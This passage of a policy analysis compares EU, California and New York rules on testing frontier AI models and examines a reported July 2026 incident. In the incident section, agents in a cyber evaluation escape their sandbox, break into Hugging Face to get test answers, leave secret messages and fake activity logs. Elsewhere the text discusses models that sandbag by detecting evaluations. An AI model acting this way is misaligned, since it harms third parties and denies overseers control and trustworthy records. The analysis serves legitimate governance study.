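The drafters published three drafts before the final text. The first appeared on 14 November 2024 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, required continuous assessment and "best-in-class" evaluation practices. According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, the draft's measures were to be proportionate to a provider's size and capacity. The drafters received 354 submissions on the first draft, and they made many of their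 later changes to the evaluation rules in response to requests to explain terms such as "scientific rigour".

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December, set out definitions and numerical targets called key performance indicators.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | State-of-the-art methods, for 80% of evaluations at the highest risk tier and 50% at lower tiers | "At least state-of-the-art" methods, with no percentage |
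| Validity | High internal and external validity for 75% of evaluations | Required of all evaluations in the full assessment |
| Reproducibility | 50% of evaluations at the highest tier reproduced | Required of all evaluations in the full assessment |
| Portability (how easily others can run the test) | 25% of evaluations fully portable, 0% for small companies | Not required |
| Elicitation | 75% of the engineering hours of the largest non-safety project at the highest tier, 33% at lower tiers | Must match likely misusers and expected use |
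| Exploratory safety research | 10% of all research hours, 0% for small companies and those that release only open-source models | Open-ended testing for each systemic risk, with no share of hours |
| Repetition | Every six months, for all evaluations relevant to the highest tier and half of those for lower tiers | Updated report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

The second draft also called for every evaluation to report its uncertainty and for a tenth of evaluations to help forecast the abilities of future models. Larger companies were to share testing advice with ten other parties and give at least five other providers or evaluators access to each of three new tools. The drafters described all the targets as preliminary.

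*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to stay within the scope of the AI Act and write less prescriptive measures focused on outcomes. The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, dropped the indicators. It had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models, down from 19 in the second, and the final text has ten. Such requests may have helped to remove the indicators, but the drafters had already said that the indicators could change and had worried about companies gaming them.

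Dropping the percentages was not entirely a loss, because a target of 75% valid evaluations would have let a quarter of the evidence fall short, and a company could have improved its score by adding easy tests. The loss is greater for elicitation. Matching a misuser's skill is a better goal than spending a set number of hours, but a regulator could have checked the hours against staff records, while a company's description of a misuser is a matter of judgement.

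The requirements for the Model Report also changed after complaints. The first draft required the report to match the documents a company used for its own decisions. Respondents warned that legal departments might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before it began. The second draft asked only for the reasoning behind the decision, and the final text keeps that approach.

The rules allowing less testing of similar models developed more gradually. The second draft encouraged companies to test less deeply when most AI safety researchers would expect two models to have very similar risks. METR's example *Safety and Security Framework*, which appears to follow the third draft, has a heading for "safely derived models". The final term, "similarly safe or safer", no longer suggests that one model must come from the other. A company can use another developer's model as a reference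 if it has the necessary information, including the model's parameters.

Criticism continued after the third draft. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another paper in the lobby register, welcomed several improvements but still found provisions "overly complex, inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements". The director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, defended rules for the models themselves by comparing them to safety standards for car engines, which apply before anyone installs the engine in a vehicle.

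### How much comes from the 2023 proposals

Shevlane and colleagues had listed qualities that evaluations for extreme risks should have. The Code has a counterpart for at least four of them.

- *Fault-finding.* Evaluators should actively search for ways in which a model fails. The Code requires open-ended testing and tests of safeguards under attack.
- *Robustness to deception.* A model should not be able to pass by behaving well only during the test. The Code requires methods that minimise this risk, and its definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. But signatories do not have to show that their methods would have caught a deceptive model.
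- *Surfacing latent abilities.* Evaluators should bring out abilities that a model has but does not readily show. The elicitation rule addresses this directly and is the closest match of the four.
- *Coverage of the whole life of a model.* The Code requires tests throughout, but only the full assessment has to meet Appendix 3. Tests at the trigger points during training can be much simpler.

The overlap in people is some evidence that the Code drew on the 2023 papers, though it is weaker evidence for the evaluation rules than for the Code as a whole. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nine of them were responsible for the safety chapter. Two of the experts had worked on the 2023 papers. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on governance.

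A third group, led by Matthias Samwald with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs, was responsible for risk assessment, including the evaluation rules. None of the three co-wrote either paper. The groups worked closely together and presented the drafts jointly, so Bengio and Anderljung had the opportunity to influence these rules. But by 2025 sandbagging and elicitation were common concerns among evaluators, and the chapter cites neither paper, so it is safer to say that the rules apply ideas from the 2023 proposals than that they copy them.

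### Who signed

The Commission's list of signatories, as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, includes Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to ALLAI, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it accepted the evaluation rules but has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign the code, arguing that taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe.

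Signing matters here only for companies whose models carry systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers but warned that the compute threshold could soon bring in many more. Meta, which has not signed, would have to satisfy the Commission by other means for any such model.

The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to keep their application of the Code consistent. When the Code came out, its lead drafters asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years. They also asked for emergency updates in rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office between reviews. A two-year cycle would put the first review in mid-2027. Until a review changes the text, the evaluation rules can stay current only through the requirement to use state-of-the-art methods, and companies and the AI Office may disagree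 about what that requirement means.

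## From a duty to test to a duty to publish in California and New York

In August 2024, almost a year before the EU published its Code of Practice, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess their largest models for grave dangers before using or releasing them. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess their models and then to do what they have published. New York's legislature also passed a bill with stricter testing rules, but replaced most of it with text from California's law before the bill took effect.

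### SB 1047: a safety determination before training

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it.

The March 2024 version of SB 1047 centred on the "positive safety determination", a finding that the developer could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability in its model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the procedure.

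1. Before training, the developer decided whether it could make the determination for the planned model. If so, it certified this under penalty of perjury to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division.
2. If not, it could train the model only under safeguards. These included protection against theft, the ability to shut the model down, and a written safety and security protocol that specified testing procedures.
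3. After training, it tested the model's capabilities thoroughly enough to find out whether it could now make the determination.
4. If it could, it sent the Division its method and results. If it could not, it had to add further safeguards before release.

Hazardous capabilities included those that appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model. Shevlane and colleagues had made a similar point about latent abilities a year earlier.

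The Chamber of Commerce called the procedure a "catch-22", arguing that a developer had to train a model in order to test it but could not train it before making the determination. This overstated the problem, at least for the March text, because a developer without a determination could still train under safeguards. The Chamber was right, though, that a developer cannot test a model before training it. A developer confident enough to make the determination in advance also did not have to run the capability tests at all, a flaw that should have worried the bill's supporters.

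An amendment in June removed the determination, by then renamed the "limited duty exemption", from the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) explains that it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill that treated all models above a certain size as inherently risky. The amendment was made in response to an industry complaint, but it broadened the duty to test, because every developer of a covered model now had to assess it.

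### The August amendments

Wiener amended the bill again in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains the changes. Three of them affected testing.

The first concerned how sure a developer had to be. The June version required a protocol that provided "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and that named specific tests sufficient to provide it. The August version required "reasonable care", a standard that courts already use in negligence cases. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive. A developer that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous has no reasonable assurance, but it may have taken reasonable care if its tests were as good as one could expect. A court could have considered how rigorously the developer had evaluated its model,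 and how its protocol compared with those of developers with comparably powerful models. The EU Code is stricter on this point because it does not accept common practice as a defence.

Earlier versions of the bill required a developer to specify its tests before training. Wiener also amended this requirement, so that the developer still needed a testing procedure before training but had to record the specific tests only before deployment. Calvin explains that testing can be iterative and that a developer may be unable to name the tests in advance.

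Finally, the amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division. Its main tasks of updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors went to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The Division would have received the developers' full protocols. With the Division gone, developers would have to publish redacted versions instead and show the complete text to the Attorney General on request.

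According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, which then gave the bill cautious support.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer's protocol to:

- identify a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether the model, or versions derived from it, posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm;
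- describe in detail how the procedure assessed the risks of later modifications, such as fine-tuning, access to new tools or the removal of safeguards;
- describe in detail how the procedure dealt with the possibility that someone could use the model to modify it or to create another covered model in a harmful way;
- state its requirements objectively and specifically enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them.

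Before release, the developer then had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to record the tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing. Like Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, the bill did not prescribe any particular test, but it did define the harms that the tests had to address, which Article 55 does not.

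### The arguments and the veto

Supporters of SB 1047 argued that it required little. The Assembly committee pointed out that the bill covered only the most expensive models and that the assessments, which it called the "bare minimum", broadly matched what the companies already claimed to do. The committee's analysis begins with an open letter that helps explain why a law was still necessary. In it, current and former employees of AI companies wrote that these companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

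Opponents doubted that anyone could apply the standard. SC Media quoted one critic who asked who would evaluate "reasonable care", and reported the objection that the requirements were premature without standardised security frameworks for AI models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the August amendments as "window dressing". The Chamber of Commerce objected to holding developers liable for what others did with their models, and feared that the shutdown requirement would keep companies from releasing models openly. The June amendments partly addressed that fear by limiting the requirement to models under the developer's control.

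The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and the governor vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons:

- By regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
- It did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and it applied stringent standards even to basic functions.
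- It lacked a foundation in an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

None of these reasons is an objection to testing. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "[s]afety protocols must be adopted", and accepted that California might have to act alone. His second reason resembles France, Germany and Italy's argument against the AI Act's rules for foundation models, which was that the risk lies in the application. The 2023 papers started from the opposite idea, that a model's own capabilities can make it dangerous.

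Calvin responded in a press release on the California State Senate website, calling the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's conclusions on 17 June 2025.

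The working group took no position on any bill. It proposed eight principles under the motto "trust but verify", several of which concern disclosure. The group found that companies had not settled on norms for what to reveal about their models, and concluded that policy should begin by requiring them to publish information. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) lists the areas the group had in mind, including risks and how developers reduce them, cybersecurity, and assessments of capabilities and risks before deployment.

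Bommasani and colleagues also noted that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, and they recommended policies that generate evidence. These two points make the best case for a duty to publish. A legislature that cannot yet tell good tests from bad ones can require companies to disclose which tests they use, so that outsiders can compare them. However, a duty to publish does not require companies to run a test, even if the comparison shows that it is necessary.

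Besides recommending disclosure, the group named third-party evaluations as a key instrument and wanted reliable ways to check companies' safety claims independently. SB 53 required disclosure but left outside checks of a model up to the developer.

The findings at the start of SB 53 are direct evidence that the law drew on the group's work. They credit the group with "sound principles" and repeat several of them almost word for word, including the aim to "protect consumers, leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices". New York's final law contains the same phrase. The link to the 2023 proposals is weaker. Anderljung and Bengio, who had both worked on those papers, were among more than twenty people who reviewed a draft in March 2025, but neither was an author.

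### What SB 53 makes a developer publish

Wiener also wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires two main kinds of document.

The frontier AI framework applies to all of a large developer's frontier models. The developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish it, and describe in it how the company "approaches" ten subjects. According to the statute in AGORA, those closest to testing are:

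- defining and assessing the thresholds by which it judges whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
- incorporating national and international standards and the industry's consensus on best practice;
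- updating the framework, including the criteria that trigger an update.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must also summarize the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. Developers can include this information in a system card or model card that they publish anyway.

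Developers may redact both documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must not make such statements about how well they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

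Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the law a pared-down successor to SB 1047 and lists what Wiener left out, including the shutdown capability, the duties before training and the annual audits. The duty of reasonable care is also missing. The law's findings still state that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but findings impose no obligation.

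SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 by requiring developers to publish a summary of their assessment results. SB 1047 would have made them publish their protocols and a redacted audit report, but the assessment results would have gone to the Attorney General.

Most of the objections in the veto message also apply to the new law. It still covers models based on their size, adds a revenue threshold that exempts more companies from its heavier duties, and applies regardless of whether a model operates in a high-risk setting. But its duties are much lighter, and a state report now supports them. Those two changes probably explain Newsom's signature better than his stated reasons for the veto do.

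### The RAISE Act from June 2025 to March 2026

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Future of Privacy Forum describes the bill as inspired by SB 1047, and the texts of the two bills support this. The RAISE Act required a "safety and security protocol", the same term SB 1047 had used, with detailed testing procedures, protections against critical harm and senior staff responsible for compliance. It also banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk and required annual audits.

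Governor Hochul objected that the obligations were too vague. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto the bill. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, negotiated a compromise that adopted much of California's text and kept some of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 based on that agreement. Her approval memo, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), already provided for a new state office to receive incident reports.

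Lawmakers introduced the promised amendment in January 2026. The Senate version, S8828, replaced Assembly bill A9449 and became chapter 96 of that year's laws in March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

New York replaced the original RAISE Act's testing procedures, ban and audits with California's framework and transparency report, the latter of which the original act had lacked. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. Its penalties for repeat violations are still higher than California's, though lower than in the original act. It also added a disclosure statement that large developers must file with the state. Cooley notes that New York dropped the whistleblower protections for AI workers, which California has.

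Two differences between the New York and California laws could affect testing. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten subjects, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York has also given a new office in the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, including power to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. California's law contains no similar power.

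### One release under three laws

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $600 million starts selling a hypothetical model, Birch, in both states in spring 2027. In its published framework, the company promises that before selling any new model, it will study whether the model helps novices plan a biological attack and test the model against simulated computer networks. On loss of control, the company says only that its staff follow the published research.

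| | SB 1047, had it become law | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training Birch | Protocol with a testing procedure | No duty specific to Birch | No duty specific to Birch |
| Tests before release | Tests suited to every kind of critical harm, including harm after modification | The biological study and the network tests | The biological study and the network tests |
| Who chooses the tests | The developer, subject to reasonable care | The developer | The developer |
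| Account of the results | Records that allow replication; outcome to the Attorney General | Public summary | Public summary |
| The same release at $200 million revenue | No change | No tests; basic facts only | No tests; basic facts only |

The laws differ most on loss of control. Under SB 1047, the company would have had to assess whether Birch could commit serious crimes with little human oversight. Reading other people's research would hardly have counted as reasonable care. The company would also have had to consider what Birch could do once a customer had fine-tuned it or given it new tools.

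SB 53 does not require the company to run a test of this kind, because the company has not promised one. The statute also does not require a threshold for each of its three routes to catastrophic risk. California's Attorney General could still argue that the framework is incomplete, because evading human control is one of those routes. The argument would be a little stronger in New York, where a company must describe "in detail" how it handles the problem, and a sentence about following the research gives little detail.

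### Is a duty to follow one's own framework a duty to test?

Other parts of SB 53, besides the words "comply with", support the answer yes. The framework must explain how the developer applies mitigations based on the results of its assessments, and the transparency report must summarise the assessments and their results. A large developer that assessed nothing would have nothing to summarise, and making up a result would breach the rule on false statements. The law therefore presupposes that large developers assess every new frontier model in some way. Birch's maker is legally obliged to carry out the biological study and the network tests, even though the state did not choose them.

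The obligation is still weaker than the one in SB 1047, partly because the word "assessment" does not clearly require tests. SB 1047 required a record of "the specific tests and test results" behind the assessment, so the developer almost certainly had to run some. The framework provisions of SB 53 do not mention tests, so a company could assess a new model by arguing that it is smaller than an earlier one and scores lower on public benchmarks. That may be a sensible way to save effort, and the EU Code allows something like it for similar models, but under conditions that the company does not set itself.

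How a company words its promises also affects whether an official can check them. If its framework commits it to a study with at least 50 participants before each release, an official can check whether the study took place. If the framework says that the company "considers evidence on biological risk as appropriate", the official has almost nothing to check. A company that promises more has more to breach, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

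The widest gap concerns changes to a company's framework. Suppose Birch's maker decides on 1 March to drop the biological study, releases Birch on 10 March and publishes the new framework on 31 March. It has met the 30-day deadline, which runs from the date of the change. A court might hold that the old framework binds the company until the new one is public, but the statute does not state this, and the way the deadline is counted suggests the opposite. The company must justify the change, but no one has to approve its reasons. Attentive readers could still notice on 10 March that the transparency report lacks the study.

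SB 1047 would also have let developers revise their protocols and publish the changes within 30 days. But the duty to assess was in the bill itself, so developers could not have changed it, and a court could have compared a developer's weakened protocol with those of its competitors.

Several pressures discourage companies from publishing weak frameworks. Customers, journalists and rival companies can read them, and a company that removes a test has to publicly explain why. The EU's rules may also help, because if a signatory to the Code copies its European testing plan into its California framework, skipping a test would also breach SB 53. These pressures are weakest for companies that don't mind criticism and haven't signed the Code, which are also the companies most likely to need a duty to test.

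New York's office could narrow the gap by requiring developers to publish more about the tests behind their summaries, which would make vague promises harder to write. But its power over reports and publications may not extend to choosing the tests, and a company that published a detailed account of a weak test would still have complied.

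## Testing during training and internal use

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its test results when it releases a model. By then the developer has finished training the model, and its engineers may have used it for months. The 2023 papers proposed that testing start much earlier.

### Why the 2023 papers wanted early tests

Shevlane and colleagues saw not training a dangerous model as the first line of defence, so they wanted developers to test smaller models before a large run and to repeat the tests during it. Developers would use the early results to forecast how the planned model would perform. Testing before internal use addressed a different risk, that a coding assistant could insert subtle vulnerabilities into the company's own software.

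Tests at the end of a long development process reveal little about the underlying model, especially if the developer has trained it further for safety. Early tests avoid this problem, but they can disrupt a company's schedule. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers to plan for possible pauses in training by having other projects ready to use the chips, and not to promise customers or investors a release date. They also thought developers might one day need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator for a risky training run.

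Forecasts from small models can be wrong because some abilities appear only at a larger scale, and performance on some tasks gets worse before it improves as models grow. Tests before training therefore cannot replace tests during it.

Anderljung and colleagues also wanted regulation to cover development. They included pre-deployment risk assessment in their four initial standards, but put pre-training assessment in a separate group of stricter practices, along with avoiding large jumps in ability from one generation of models to the next. They described these stricter practices as nascent and in need of further development, so a legislator who wanted to adopt only the more mature ideas had a reason to begin with assessment before release.

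### What the laws require before release

SB 1047 went furthest towards early testing, because it would have required developers to have safeguards and a testing procedure in place before training began. It did not require them to test smaller models first. Developers would have had to assess a model for critical harm before releasing it or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, so their engineers could not have used an unassessed model for everyday coding.

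SB 53 has no testing duty tied to the start of training. A large developer's framework must cover internal use and, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes, the security of unreleased model weights (the files that contain a trained model). The developer must also send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. According to Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, these summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. Cal OES accepts them confidentially, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

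New York's final RAISE Act contains the same duty, with the same default of three months. In both states, the word "any" weakens the duty by limiting it to assessments that the developer chooses to make or has promised in its framework. Smaller frontier developers do not have to send summaries.

In the EU, a provider's notification to the Commission about compute can come before training starts, but under the Code of Practice the full assessment and the report to the AI Office are due only when the model goes on the market. Until then, a signatory needs to run only the light tests at its trigger points.

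Suppose the maker of Birch, the larger of the two invented models, has annual revenue of $600 million and has signed the Code. Birch is its first model with systemic risk. The dates in this example are also invented.

| Date | Event | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | The company estimates that Birch will need 3×10^26 operations | No duty specific to Birch | Notify the Commission by 15 December |
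| 1 January 2027 | Training begins | No duty specific to Birch | Approve the Framework by 12 January and send it to the AI Office within 5 business days |
| January to April | Training continues | Only the tests that the company's own framework promises | Light tests at the chosen trigger points |
| 1 May | Engineers start using Birch for their daily work | Review assessments before extensive internal use; send summaries of any assessment of internal use | Light tests if wider access is a trigger point |
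| 1 September | Birch goes on sale | Publish the transparency report | Complete the full assessment and deliver the Model Report |

The AI Office would know about Birch for more than eight months before receiving the full results. California and New York might receive a summary in the summer, but the developer would not have to tell either state about Birch during training unless there was a reportable incident. The revoked federal order was the only American text that required reports on training itself.

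The right-hand column applies if internal use does not count as placing Birch on the market. As Andrš pointed out, internal use can sometimes count, even if the company never sells the model. In that case the full European duties would apply from 1 May.

### The July 2026 incident

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI used agents (AI systems that work through a task on their own) built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity and confined the agents to a test environment without internet access. Without being told to, the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and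 data, to get the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its part in it on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

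In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues warned that evaluations could themselves cause harm. In their extreme case, a badly managed test of whether a model could spread on its own might lead to the model actually spreading. They recommended isolating risky models, including by tightly controlling their network access.

No American law required the test. OpenAI was running a dangerous capability evaluation of the kind the 2023 papers had asked for, and it removed the filters to measure ability accurately. The containment failed, but SB 53 sets no standard for how secure a test environment must be. The law could apply if OpenAI did not use controls it had promised in its published framework, or if it made misleading statements about them.

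California officials concluded that the state did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

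Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a kind that did not occur here, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions in July:

1. *The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.* This was possible, but public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
2. *This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.* Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguably true, since the test was meant to measure hacking on set tasks and not deception.
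3. *It demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.* They considered this the hardest condition to meet, because the breach injured nobody and caused limited financial damage.

The law's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception in question. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is therefore too broad.

The evidence on the first condition has since become stronger. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, published an investigation that, by Mission Local's account, found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Snow had given his view more than two weeks earlier. The third condition remains doubtful, but the state may not have had these facts,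 so its conclusion should not be read as a ruling on them.

OpenAI restricted the investigation to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded, so they could describe what the agents did but could not judge whether the company should have stopped the tests sooner.

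New York's and Illinois's laws define a critical safety incident the same way California's does, so they would raise the same doubts. Neither was in force in July. The original RAISE Act, which defined an incident more loosely, would more likely have required a report.

The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents may not extend to the July incident, because the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx notes that this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Some legal experts conclude that the Act did not apply to the incident.

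A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a different view. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also argue that this incident was reportable, though future ones may not be.

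The official's reading allows a breakout to be investigated but does little to prevent one, because if the Act starts to apply only when a model escapes, it cannot have required the provider to secure the test environment beforehand. The Commission's position would be stronger for a model already on the EU market when the test took place, because the exclusion covers only activity before a model is placed on the market. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes only one of the two models as unreleased.

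Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient and asked for more, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

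None of the frontier laws clearly required a halt. OpenAI voluntarily paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right that the bill would have required more of OpenAI, including the ability to shut down its models. But the bill's required assessment did not apply to models used only for evaluation, so OpenAI could have run the same test without one. The bill's definition of a safety incident fits an actual escape better than a controlled test, though a court might have found that no report was due.

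California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under law older and more general than SB 53, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes he wants the court to order include monitoring systems and secure test environments. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. If Bonta wins, a court order could impose testing duties that the legislature left out of SB 53.

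### Should the law cover models before release?

The July incident involved an unreleased model, so a rule that starts at release would have come too late. Arnold and Llerena argue that such cases will become more common because developers will usually be the first to use their most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. If developers also use these models to speed up their own research, the gap between what companies know and what governments know will widen.

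OpenAI now accepts part of this argument. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposal defines these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not a model that disables its developer's monitoring without affecting anyone outside the company, which is the behaviour alignment evaluations look for.

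One objection to early reporting is that it could expose trade secrets, since test results for an unreleased model can show rivals what a company is about to sell. Shevlane and colleagues worried that rivals might respond by rushing out their own models and spending less time on safety. They suggested that developers share alignment problems promptly but report dangerous capabilities to one another only when a model passes a high threshold, and wait until deployment to share more. Confidential reports to a government, such as California's summaries, largely avoid this problem. But Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict sharing of the information, because the federal government may be the only body able to act on a threat to national security.

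It is reasonable to object to full evaluations at every stage, because a training run produces many intermediate versions and a month of expert testing on each would halt development. The Code's lighter tests at trigger points are a sensible alternative, though they may miss an ability that only careful elicitation would reveal. Arnold and Llerena recommend regular reports instead of reports tied to each release, which also reduces the pressure to rush an assessment before a launch. After an incident, a company could send a short notice first and the details once it has dealt with the problem.

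The objection about research freedom is stronger. Safety researchers sometimes have to remove a model's safeguards, or train a model to misbehave, to learn how dangerous it could become. Companies would also have a reason to test less if a law punished them for what their tests revealed. These are reasons not to restrict what researchers may study, but much weaker reasons to leave test environments unregulated. Researchers could still choose their experiments if they were required to contain a model, monitor it and report an escape. Requiring a regulator's approval before training would restrict them far more, and the regulator would have to rely on small models, which are an uncertain guide to larger ones.

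Some opponents of state rules want federal regulation instead. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he didn't regret his opposition. He wants a federal AI safety institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the kind of training he blames for the incident. The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, which would leave internal testing to the states and the companies for now.

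Any government that acts would have to avoid the flaw in the summaries that California and New York require. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company gains by doing a weak one or none. A short list of compulsory checks before extensive internal use would remove much of that incentive, even if the results stayed confidential.

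## Outside evaluators and auditors

A developer can more easily get away with a weak risk assessment if nobody outside the company examines it. The 2023 papers proposed three roles for outsiders. Outside researchers get access to a model and study whatever they choose. External evaluators test it for particular dangers and report what they find. Auditors examine the developer to see whether its assessments are sound and whether it followed its own procedures or the law.

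Shevlane and colleagues used the term "external model audit" for an external evaluation that informs a judgement about safety, and separately called for audits of developers' risk assessments. They also suggested a minimum testing period before release, including outsiders' time with the model, and an audit of the developer's decision to release a model that later proved unsafe.

Almost all of the 51 experts surveyed in 2023 supported third-party model audits. According to Anderljung and colleagues, 87% supported audits of a company's governance, and 84% wanted independent researchers to have access to released models.

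Anderljung and colleagues also set conditions for useful outside scrutiny:

- *Expertise.* Outsiders need enough experience with the newest models to judge them well, because bringing out a model's abilities is partly an "art".
- *Access.* They need to test the model under conditions close to real use, including features that customers would get.
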